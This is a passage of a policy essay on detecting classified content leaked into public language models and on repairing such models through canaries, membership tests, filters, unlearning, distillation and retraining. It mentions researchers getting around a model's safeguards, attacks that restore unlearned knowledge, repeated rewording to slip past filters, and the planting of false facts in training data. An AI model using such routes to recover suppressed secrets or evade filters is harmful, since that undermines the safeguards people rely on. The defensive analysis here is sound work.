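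The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One exposure to a document made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average, after allowing for changes in its partner. The included document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, and the AUC was 0.77. But at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test detected only 3.8 per cent of the included documents. For scientific papers, the share detected rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each.

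### Why most alarms would be false

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the tested documents were in the training data. If that share is π, the true-positive rate is *T* and the false-positive rate is *F*, the share of alarms that are correct is

π*T* / [π*T* + (1 − π)*F*].

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) uses this share, called the positive predictive value, to account for how rare training documents may be.

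Suppose a laboratory tests a million classified documents on a public model trained on 100 of them, so π is one in 10,000. The table uses the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured. The adjusted score divides each document's score by an estimate of its random error.

| Test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure, *F* = 1% | 3.8 | 9,999 | 1 in 2,600 |
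| One exposure, *F* = 0.1% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| One exposure, adjusted score, *F* = 0.1% | 2.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 340 |
| Eight exposures, *F* = 1% | 79 | 9,999 | 1 in 130 |

A stricter threshold makes the simple score worse, because it removes correct alarms faster than false ones. To still catch 3.8 documents with only as many false alarms as correct ones, the laboratory would need a false-positive rate of about four in a million. Verifying that rate with a matched comparison would require at least 260,000 similar documents that the model had never seen.

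*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) points out that uncertain alarms can still be worth investigating further. For example, a laboratory could try to extract the highest-scoring documents from the model, but it could not reasonably accuse a vendor based on one alarm.

Testing many documents together works much better than testing one, because their small increases add up while random errors tend to cancel. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The test needs 87 pairs if the only available reference is the published checkpoint from before the suspect stage of training. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for routine checks. If one public model in 1,000 were contaminated, the test would produce about 60 false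 alarms for every correct detection, so a laboratory would need more pairs and a stricter threshold.

A collection test therefore works well for a reused checkpoint, which could carry traces of the whole archive, but poorly for a few stray files. If only one document in a hundred had leaked, the average increase would be a hundredth as large, and the laboratory would need roughly 130,000 pairs instead of 13.

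The pairs must also be well matched. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on scientific papers made other papers that the model never saw about 4 per cent more probable per token, a larger effect than the 2 per cent that came from seeing a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a vendor trained a model on newly published nuclear physics, classified reports might become more probable even if the model had never seen any.

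Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that a data owner usually can't establish the false-positive rate, since that would require versions of the model trained without the data. They accept extraction as sound evidence, along with tests that use planted markers or watermarks. Before training a derivative, a laboratory could solve part of this problem by pairing similar reports and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair to withhold from training, as Banaei and colleagues did. It could then use the withheld reports as a matched comparison when testing any public model it later suspected.

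### Taking the model to the secret text

Both tests require the tester to have the text. If the text is classified, only the government and its cleared contractors can run them directly. An academic who suspected a leak could not test for it or check a laboratory's results.

The laboratory also cannot use the vendor's website, because typing in a classified prefix would spill classified information. If the vendor later trained on the prompt, the test could cause the contamination it was meant to detect. An unclassified prefix is safer, but a successful test would still make the chatbot send the classified continuation to an unclassified computer. The choice of prefix could also reveal which documents matter to the laboratory.

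The laboratory therefore has to bring the public model's weights onto the classified network, as with the ancestry tests, and the vendor of a closed model has to agree to supply them. To prevent a leak rather than discover one afterwards, the laboratory would need each new model before its release. It would also need a suitable reference model, such as a checkpoint from before the suspect stage of training, and vendors rarely publish such checkpoints.

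The results would be hard to share because a list of classified passages that a public model can complete would itself be classified. The model's vendor would need staff with security clearances to examine it.

A weaker test doesn't need the vendor's permission. Staff could ask the public model many harmless questions, carry the answers onto the classified network and search the archive for matches. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier research that used the same approach with public data, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. No secret text would move between the model and the classified network unless the model's answers contained some. However, the search would miss any memorised text that harmless questions don't lead the model to produce.

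The laboratory could also test the public model on unclassified, unpublished documents from the same archive. If a classified checkpoint had reached the public model, traces of these documents would probably have come with it. Anyone the laboratory trusted with the documents could run this test once a classification reviewer had approved the selection.

### Facts in different words

Synthetic data and engineers' memories would usually carry facts in new wording. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased training text can keep sensitive information without matching the original, so a test for the original wording could miss it. Even a change of format can reduce the measured effect, which was only about a third as large when Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers but tested with text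 taken from the PDF versions.

If the laboratory had approved synthetic data for release, it could test whether a public model had memorised the wording. It should keep an exact copy of every page it releases so that it can run this test if someone later finds a secret in one. It couldn't do the same for text an engineer wrote from memory, because it would have no copy.

The alternative is to ask about the facts themselves. Suppose the biscuit company writes 20 questions about 20 different secrets, each with four plausible options. A model that picks answers at random will get about five right, and its chance of getting at least 12 right is less than one in 1,000. But a capable model can use general baking knowledge to choose between the options. The company would therefore have to compare the model's score with that of a similar model that could not have learned the recipes, and rule out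 other ways of reaching the answers.

With the weights, the company could compute the probability the model assigns to every baking time from 1 to 60 minutes and compare the results with the base model's. If the correct answer, "eleven", had risen from thirtieth place to second, the model would still answer wrongly, but the change would be evidence that it had learned something. Averaging such changes over many secret quantities would make the test more sensitive. The company should also phrase each question in several ways, since a model may respond to one wording and not another.

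Question-based tests cover only the facts that somebody thought to ask about, and the questions and answer options may be classified. A model may also refuse to answer, or fail every question while still holding a trace of the fact, as O'Neill and colleagues found with invented facts. Even if a model answers the direct question wrongly, it could reveal a secret through a calculation, like the one with the trays on the oven belt.

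## How can a leak be told from a correct inference from open sources?

If the vendor's public chatbot says that ginger biscuits bake for eleven minutes, it may have learned the figure from the secret recipe. It may also have found the figure in an old trade manual, worked it out from the biscuits' thickness and the oven temperature, or guessed. Extraction and membership tests may not show which of these happened if the training data paraphrased the recipe.

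How much a correct answer proves depends on how often a clean model would give it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

*R* = P(answer | leak) / P(answer | no leak).

If a model that had learned the recipe would output "eleven" 90 per cent of the time and a clean model 10 per cent, *R* is 9. An investigator who initially assumed that one public model in 1,000 was contaminated should then raise that estimate to about one in 112 for a model that gave this answer. If the secret were a random eight-digit batch number, a clean model would produce it by chance about once in 90 million attempts, so one correct answer would be almost conclusive. The chance that a clean model gives the correct answer, which is the denominator of *R*, is hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance how much of a secret a capable outsider could work out.

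### Three physicists and a log of hints

In Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, young physicists with no weapons background tried to design a nuclear weapon from published literature alone. They finished after about three person-years of work. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a laboratory official later told them that their device would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's. The participants were unusually able, but their success shows that a correct answer to even a very hard weapons question doesn't prove a leak.

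The experiment is evidence of inference only because the laboratory controlled what the physicists learned. Under the rules reproduced in Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), the physicists had to avoid classified information and be able to identify every unclassified source. They could discuss the substance of their work with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

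The physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, so they kept a log of possible leaks. They had speculated about a paperweight, probably only because they had seen it on a colleague's desk. Another time, a secretary hurried to collect notices of a seminar that had gone out before anyone declassified them, and the physicists inferred from the commotion that the subject mattered to the laboratory. They observed that their colleagues' casual remarks would have meant nothing coming from people who knew nothing about weapons.

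The physicists, working independently, also got some figures that disagreed with the calculations of two laboratory critics, who used computer programs the physicists didn't have. A model that derives a quantity would probably also get a different value from the laboratory's. A match to several decimal places would therefore suggest copying, although a match to a rounded figure would not.

Nobody keeps such a log for a commercial model. The vendor could search the training data for a published source of the fact, but staff without security clearances wouldn't know what to search for. The laboratory would know, but it would need the vendor to share the data.

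### Shared mistakes

In the case against *The Progressive*, the two sides disagreed about how Morland had learned what was in his article. The government said he must have had "significant guidance" from someone with access to secrets. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the design concepts in the article were not in the public literature. Experts on the other side, quoted in the magazine's *The United States vs. The Progressive*, thought an independent panel might well find that competent scientists could reach those concepts by reasoning from public documents.

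In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) found that the disputed article contained concepts he could not locate in public sources. But he accepted that a skilled person can learn things without access to secrets, as G. I. Taylor did when he calculated the force of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

The public sources also included secrets, because officials had declassified two reports by mistake and the Los Alamos library had kept them on open shelves. In a second ruling that June, Warren could not determine whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the vital data. A model trained on a scan of such a report could state a classified fact even if its vendor had never worked for a weapons laboratory.

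Officials then looked for leaks by comparing texts. The Washington Post's *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (1979) reports that their suspicions grew when a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter repeated some of Morland's mistakes. The *Sentinel*'s managing editor replied that both men could have used the same public materials. Officials also found that a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, contained wording similar to that in the government's secret court filings. Similarity to a secret document is stronger evidence of a leak than a shared mistake, unless the wording comes from an older public text.

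The editor's explanation applies even more strongly to language models, which learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a direct relationship between the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports average agreement of 87 per cent among models that failed the same legal questions.

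A model's confidence doesn't distinguish leaks from common misconceptions either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were both highly confident in some of the same wrong answers to science questions, though the sample had only 12 such questions.

A mistake found only in the classified archive would be much better evidence of a leak. If a typist once entered nineteen minutes instead of nine in the company's shortbread recipe, knowledge of baking would not lead a model to "nineteen". If a public model gave that answer and its older versions never had, the change would be hard to explain without a leak.

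### Comparing the model with its older siblings

A laboratory can estimate how a model that was never exposed to classified material would answer by testing earlier models from the same vendor. These models must predate both the classified derivative and its logs, so that they could not have been exposed. The laboratory asks each model the same questions several times, with the same settings.

A newer model may do better because it reasons better or was trained on more text. The laboratory therefore also needs control questions about similar secrets that were not in the derivative's training data, such as those in reports the laboratory withheld at random. General improvement should raise the scores on both sets equally. The table shows invented results for 200 questions of each kind about the company's recipes.

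| Recipes | Older sibling | Suspect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to train the derivative | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Withheld at random | 42% | 47% | 5 points |

The suspect model gained 17 points more on the recipes used in training than on the withheld ones. If the four scores vary independently, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 comparisons. The method works best for leaks through weights, because an engineer's memory or a chat log could also contain the withheld recipes, which would raise both scores and hide the leak.

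The laboratory should also compare changes in confidence. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) divides the suspect model's probability for a text by the average probability under several reference models. If the suspect gives "eleven" a probability of 45 per cent and three siblings used as reference models give it 5, 10 and 15 per cent, the ratio is 4.5. The laboratory can then check whether the ratios for the withheld recipes are just as high.

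*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure of shared errors. Two models answer each question five times, and every answer from one is paired with every answer from the other. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one answer is wrong. Suppose the derivative always gives the wrong answer "nineteen" for the shortbread, while the suspect gives "nineteen" three times and "nine" twice. Fifteen of the 25 pairs match, so the score is 0.6. An older sibling that never gives "nineteen" scores zero.

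One sibling model is not enough, because research findings differ on how similar sibling models normally are. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models on numerical estimates, although all the models tended to err in the same direction.

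It would also help to know how well today's clean models answer weapons questions. NNSA may have a good idea from its tests of Claude, but the figures Anthropic announced measure its classifier's performance, not the accuracy of Claude's answers.

Changing the question can show whether a model calculated its answer. If the company asks about a biscuit twice as thick, a model that calculates baking times should give a longer time, while one that has only memorised the recipe may still output "eleven". A capable model could have memorised the recipe and also be able to calculate baking times, so this test would rarely show where the original answer came from.

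The comparison fails if the fact became public after the vendor trained the siblings. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because people discuss him elsewhere on the internet. A classified fact can likewise leave traces in talks, news reports and other people's guesses. The cleanest test therefore uses something random that nobody has any reason to repeat.

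### One string out of a thousand

A canary is a random, harmless string that the laboratory plants in its classified training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used sentences such as "The random number is 281265017". Before training, the laboratory lists *N* = 1,000 such strings and plants only one, chosen at random. Later it ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability that a public model assigns to each.

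A model with no connection to the laboratory may well prefer some strings to others, for example those that begin with a zero. This doesn't matter, because its preferences can't depend on a draw it never encountered. Whatever order it puts the strings in, the planted one is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions. The chance that it comes first is 1/1,000. The chance that it is among the first *r* is *r*/*N*, so a planted string at rank *r* has the p-value

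*p* = *r* / *N*.

If the planted string ties with others, the laboratory should rank it last among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate can't exceed this value if the draw is uniform and independent of the model's training. The laboratory doesn't need a sibling, a reference model or knowledge of the vendor's data.

*The Secret Sharer* expresses the same result in bits, as the "exposure" of a canary:

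exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

A string ranked first of 1,000 has an exposure of about 10 bits. A single appearance in the training data may not be enough to reach that. Tan and colleagues measured 4.5 bits for a number that appeared once, which would move a canary only to about 44th place (1,000 / 2^4.5). They measured 18.9 bits for four appearances, which would be more than enough for first place. The laboratory should therefore plant each canary several times.

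It should also plant several different ones, each drawn from its own list. If three canaries all rank first, the chance of a coincidence is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Mixed results need more care. Suppose two canaries have p-values of 0.01 and 0.02, with a product *q* of 0.0002. Many other pairs of p-values would give a product at least as small, and adding up their probabilities gives

*q* + ∫ (*q*/*x*) d*x* = *q*(1 − ln *q*) ≈ 0.0019,

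where the integral runs from *q* to 1. Simply multiplying the p-values would have overstated the evidence about tenfold. For *m* canaries, the combined p-value is

*q* × Σⱼ (−ln *q*)ʲ / *j*!, with *j* running from 0 to *m* − 1.

If some canaries may not have reached the model, it is simpler to count how many land in the top ten. Each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so by luck, and the chance that at least three of the ten canaries do is about one in 8,800.

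Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. With one canary and a threshold of one in 1,000, a laboratory that tested 50 clean models would have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. It can avoid this by using a million candidate strings instead of 1,000. The extra strings take up no space in the training data, since only the canary is planted there.

Since the strings contain no secrets, the laboratory could test a public model over the internet if the vendor's service gives token probabilities. It should always submit the whole list, because if it submitted only the planted string and the vendor trained on that prompt, the next model would fail the test without any leak. To convince outsiders that it didn't choose the string afterwards, the laboratory could publish a hash of its choice before training, again adding a long, secret random number to prevent guessing.

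### What a canary survives

A canary shows that text or weights came from the place where the laboratory planted it, but not that any particular fact came from there too. Planting a different canary in each document collection, and another in the chat logs, would help investigators identify the source.

| Route | Would a random string survive? |
|---|---|
| Reused checkpoint | Probably, unless later training erased it |
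| Merged adapter | Probably, but with a weaker trace |
| Logged feedback | Yes, if someone copied the text that contained it and the vendor trained on that text; not in ratings alone |
| Synthetic data and tests | Rarely, because the derivative seldom writes it |
| Distillation | Rarely through sampled text; untested for soft labels on unrelated text |
| Engineers' memories | Almost certainly not |

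Meeus and colleagues measured how much harder it is to detect canaries from a model's synthetic text than from the model itself. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on film reviews or news items with canaries planted among them, had it write similar texts, and tried to detect the canaries from those texts alone. A canary had to appear about eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model. The more random a canary looked, the better the model memorised it, but the less it influenced the synthetic text. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an improbable ending were easier to detect from the synthetic text, because ordinary prompts could lead the model into them.

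A laboratory could instead spread a marker through the synthetic text before releasing it. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) rephrases a data set so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together unusually often, then checks whether a suspect model's writing favours those pairs over others. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) also tests a model's outputs, for signs that it was fine-tuned on watermarked data. Either method might show that a model was trained on the released pages, but if an engineer wrote the facts down from memory, the new text would not contain the pattern.

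### Planted false facts

A false fact is more likely than a random string to survive a paraphrase. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. They added varied descriptions of it to the training data of small models, then compared each model's probability for the invented description with that for 1,000 alternatives, such as a pie from France with turkey.

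The test detected the pie reliably once the training data contained at least 256 descriptions of it, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The trace survived later training, and the researchers could check for it by asking the model plain questions. It was weaker when the descriptions varied more in style or the training data grew. An automatic filter built to remove repeated patterns caught random strings but missed the descriptions of the pie.

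This method's strength is also a danger for a weapons laboratory, because the derivative model would present the false fact as confidently as a true one to scientists who might act on it. A false material property could enter a calculation and then a report, and a later model could learn it from that report. The laboratory could keep a secret register of its false facts and have software warn users, but the warning would not reach anyone who had copied the figure elsewhere.

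An invented fact with no technical use, such as a conference that never took place, would be safer, but an engineer or a synthetic data program looking for useful physics would probably leave it out. The false facts most likely to be copied along with the secrets are the ones that could do the most harm, so random strings are the better choice wherever they can survive copying.

### Why the public may never hear the result

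The result of even a conclusive test might stay secret. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) sets out a "no comment" policy for people with access to classified information. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information in the open literature, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Staff may not even reveal that a document is under review, and only the person who submitted it may learn the outcome. Anyone who deliberately confirms classified information can face administrative, civil or criminal penalties.

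The bulletin predates modern chatbots, and a reply that only one user sees may not count as open literature, but the reasons for the policy still apply. If the laboratory announced that a public model had answered 14 of 20 classified questions correctly, people would start asking that model about weapons. Announcing a canary result would have a similar effect because, although the result contains no secret, it would identify a model that had learned from a classified archive.

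While arguing about secrecy in the *Progressive* case, the parties agreed in writing that one of the wrongly released reports revealed what the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Anyone who had copied the report at the library then knew that it contained that secret.

Evidence that an answer came from open sources may be just as hard to publish. When the Department of Energy released its records of the Nth Country Experiment, it withheld the physicists' whole list of unclassified sources. A laboratory that traced a model's answer to three old journal articles might be unable to name them, because doing so would show others which articles to combine.

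The department may make an exception and discuss a disclosure when safety or public health requires it, and it must consider declassifying information if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. But the bulletin warns that even a selective "no comment" can confirm a secret. If a laboratory declared four public models free of classified information and refused to discuss a fifth, people would suspect the fifth. Outside these exceptions, the consistent course is to say nothing about any model, so the absence of announced leaks is weak evidence that none has happened.

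## What can be done once a public model is found to hold classified content?

The "no comment" policy stops officials from announcing a leak, but they still have to act on one. A classified fact in a public model is a classified spill, because the information is on a system not approved to hold it. US agencies have a standard procedure for spills, but it depends on finding the information on a storage device and erasing it. That can't be done with a model's weights, so the vendor has to hide the fact, try to train it away or rebuild the model.

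### Report, isolate, assess, clean

The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) sets out the minimum response. It covers ordinary national security information. The Department of Energy has separate authority over Restricted Data, but the steps are a reasonable guide to both.

Whoever finds the spill must immediately tell the information's owner, the security managers and an incident response centre. A federal security control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *IR-09 Information Spillage Response*, also requires the alert to go through a channel not involved in the spill. Quoting the chatbot's answer in an email to the vendor would put the secret on another unapproved system, so the laboratory would have to brief cleared vendor staff in person or over a classified network.

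The next step is to isolate the model, which a vendor can do quickly if it serves the model itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case unrelated to classified data. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on its own services on July 1, but had to re-enable the model separately on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A vendor isolating a contaminated model would likewise have to cut off access through every partner that offers it.

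Isolating the model must also preserve evidence, so the vendor should move one copy of the weights, training data and logs to a classified system. If it deleted them all, nobody could work out how the secret got in.

The instruction then lists 15 questions for a formal inquiry. One is whether the information was properly classified. If the Department of Energy decides that the information is now harmless, the department can declassify it, and nobody has to repair anything. Another is whether further inquiry would increase the damage. Thousands of test questions to the public chatbot, for example, would leave a record of what the government was looking for.

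The hardest question is where the information is now stored. The table shows where it might be if a vendor had served a contaminated model for several months.

| Copy | Who controls it | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, checkpoints and backups | Vendor | Keep one copy as evidence and erase the rest |
| Weights on partners' clouds | Vendor and partners | Stop the service and erase every copy |
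| Versions fine-tuned for customers | Vendor, partner or customer | Rebuild them on a clean model |
| Saved conversations | Vendor and customers | Search them for the secret, which only cleared people can do |
| Models trained on its answers | Vendor, customers or competitors | Test them, if their owners agree |

The instruction lists seven options for the last step, cleaning up, from deleting a file to giving up the storage device. They work for saved conversations. For the weights, the vendor can erase the whole model or relabel it as classified and move it to a suitable network, but no option removes one fact and leaves the rest intact.

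The instruction also applies to companies that have no contract with the government, but only "to the extent practical". Even a contract doesn't guarantee a prompt response. C4ISRNET's *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage* (2020) quotes a Pentagon inspector general's finding that classified information stayed unprotected on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. Neither the contractor nor the agency responsible, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, had dealt with the spill.

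### Weights that anyone can download

If the vendor has published the weights, it can't recall them. It can publish a clean replacement and ask hosting sites to take down the old weights, which would stop casual downloads. But people would still have copies on their own computers, along with compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions. Lineage records are too patchy for the vendor to find them all.

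Anyone who holds the weights can run them without the vendor's filters and train them further. The remedies below can therefore fix the vendor's next release but not the copies already in circulation.

### Blocking the answers

The fastest repair is a filter that stops the model from giving the answer. Before Anthropic restored Fable 5, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends the user to an older model. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

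A filter leaves the secret in the weights. If each differently worded attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that looks for the baking time would also miss the calculation with the trays on the oven belt.

A filter precise enough to block only the classified fact would itself be a classified derivative, so the vendor would probably have to block the whole subject, including many legitimate questions. Filters are therefore suitable only for the first days or weeks, while the vendor prepares a better repair.

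### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular content. The developer collects examples of that content (the forget set) and examples of what the model should still do well (the retain set). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a simple version that minimises

*L* = −*L*_forget + *L*_retain,

where each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts that set. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set.

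McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, try to limit the side effects. They change the weights by

*u* = η*G*⁻¹*g*,

where *g* is the direction that increases the forget-set loss fastest, η is the step size and *G* measures how much changes to the weights disturb the model's other answers. In the simplest case, if a change to one weight disturbs those answers nine times as much as the same change to another, the method moves the first weight only a ninth as far.

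This was tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.4 to 57.2.

After 200 more training steps, with eight examples in each, the model had regained nearly all its accuracy on the biology questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which regained 27 and 30 percentage points after two common unlearning methods. Some other methods seemed to resist the retraining only because they had ruined the model's general abilities.

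A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites research that found unlearning no more robust than ordinary refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearning is fragile because most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and later training easily reverses those changes. Its method changes weaker patterns and holds up better. But newer methods still have limits. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), ten passes of retraining raised a measure of recovered text from below 0.09 to 0.999 for one older method and to 0.752 for the most resistant method.

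That experiment retrained the models on the forgotten examples themselves, which an outsider wouldn't have if the examples were classified. Substitutes such as paraphrases recovered far less. Results differ on whether training on unrelated text restores the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few related examples fully restored it and unrelated ones did not, whereas McKinney and colleagues found that ordinary Wikipedia text undid two older methods. The studies tested different unlearning methods, which may explain the difference. Either result is a problem for a vendor that keeps training its model on new physics papers, because a routine update could bring the secret back.

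Knowledge that a model has been made to forget can sometimes be recovered without retraining. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing methods of removing knowledge fail when developers compress a model to 4 bits per weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, cites a study that recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to prompts.

A vendor that controls the weights can repeat the removal. McKinney and colleagues found that adding the same change *u* to a retrained model suppressed the knowledge again with little downside, even when the retraining used part of the forget set. They say their method isn't an effective defence once attackers have the weights.

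Secrecy adds a difficulty that these experiments didn't face. If the forget set consists of classified documents, the unlearning has to happen on a classified network, and the repaired weights then have to be moved off it. A rule against moving weights off such a network would therefore forbid the repair. The vendor also couldn't keep *u* on its ordinary computers, because *u* was computed from classified documents. The vendor could instead use public texts on the same subject as the forget set, but this would remove more than the secret. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that unlearning can badly damage closely related, harmless knowledge while general test scores stay high.

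### Distilling the model into new weights

Lee and colleagues showed that changing a model's answers isn't enough, because its weights can keep some knowledge that the answers no longer reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model until it imitated the oracle almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on some Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

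A new model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the oracle did not have this advantage, and relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same approach worked when the teacher was a model that had merely unlearned Korean. The student learned the teacher's good English but acquired little of its hidden Korean.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method, called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

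(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise. A larger α removes more hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, and the researchers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

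These results came from models with 100 to 300 million parameters. On the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, UNDO made unlearning more durable but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88 per cent, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that they trained the student on too little text, equal to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data.

Distillation is especially useful if the vendor doesn't know which documents contained the secret. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, so the text used for distillation can still include the page with the secret, provided the teacher has unlearned it. The student in Borkar and colleagues' experiment also inherited very little of what its teacher had memorised, which is encouraging. But Lee and colleagues removed a whole language and two kinds of arithmetic, not a single fact. UNDO's student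 also keeps part of its teacher's weights, which could help hidden transfer, so a student with entirely new random weights would be safer.

### Rolling back and retraining

A vendor can return to a checkpoint from before the contamination and train forward again without the tainted material, which avoids the need for unlearning. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the amount of text repeated. If the secret entered during the last 50 billion of 15 trillion training tokens, repeating that part takes about one three-hundredth of the computing of a full run.

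Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the vendor knows when the secret entered training. Good lineage records would show this. Without them, the laboratory could test saved checkpoints for a planted canary. Searching 64 checkpoints in order of date would take six tests, since each test halves the range. But a faint trace might not show up in the first contaminated checkpoints, so the vendor should restart from a checkpoint earlier than the last one that tested clean. It must also discard the saved optimiser state and any training text, ratings or test results that the contaminated model helped to produce.

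If the secret were in an unmerged adapter or a separate expert, the vendor could delete that part and avoid even this effort. If the whole run began from a classified checkpoint, no later checkpoint would be clean.

Retraining the model from random weights is the surest remedy and the most expensive. Researchers judge unlearning methods by how closely they match the results of retraining, and newer methods still fall short. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges this of its own method. Retraining removes classified content only if the vendor leaves that content out of the new training data. If a classified fact arrived in a batch of synthetic problems, the vendor should drop the whole batch, because its uncleared staff couldn't identify which part was classified. While the new model trains, the vendor could serve an older one that predates the contamination.

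### What a repair reveals

Outsiders can notice a withdrawal almost immediately. On the evening Fable 5 was suspended, the programmer Willison (2026) was sending it a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and returned an error a minute later. If a vendor known for nuclear work withdrew a model that abruptly and without explanation, people who had saved its answers would start searching them.

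A narrow repair could reveal even more. Someone who sent the same questions before and after an update could see which ones were newly blocked. Unlearning also leaves signs. McKinney and colleagues found that their method and an older one made a model write gibberish about some topics near the forgotten material. A competitor with access to token probabilities from both versions could compare them for every baking time from 1 to 60 minutes. "Eleven" would show the largest fall because the vendor had tried to remove it.

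Rolling back or retraining the model would reveal less than the cheaper repairs, because a rebuilt model differs from the old one in thousands of ways and the vendor could release it as an ordinary new version. The more expensive repairs are therefore better for secrecy as well as security.

The National Archives faced a similar problem with paper records. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that agencies had removed at least 25,315 records from the open shelves since 1995, not counting the Department of Energy's withdrawals of Restricted Data. It concluded that withdrawing a record could increase the damage by drawing "undue attention" to it, and often did little good if someone had already published it elsewhere. The CIA had also withdrawn many records that contained nothing classified, to disguise what it was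 protecting. A vendor could copy this tactic by blocking or unlearning harmless subjects along with the secret one, but its customers would lose correct information without being able to find out why.

### Quiet repair or disclosure

The case for repairing a model quietly is strongest when the vendor controls every copy and few people have seen the classified answer. The vendor can switch users to an older model and rebuild the contaminated one without saying why. Foreign intelligence services would learn from an announcement which saved conversations to examine, and the government couldn't undo that.

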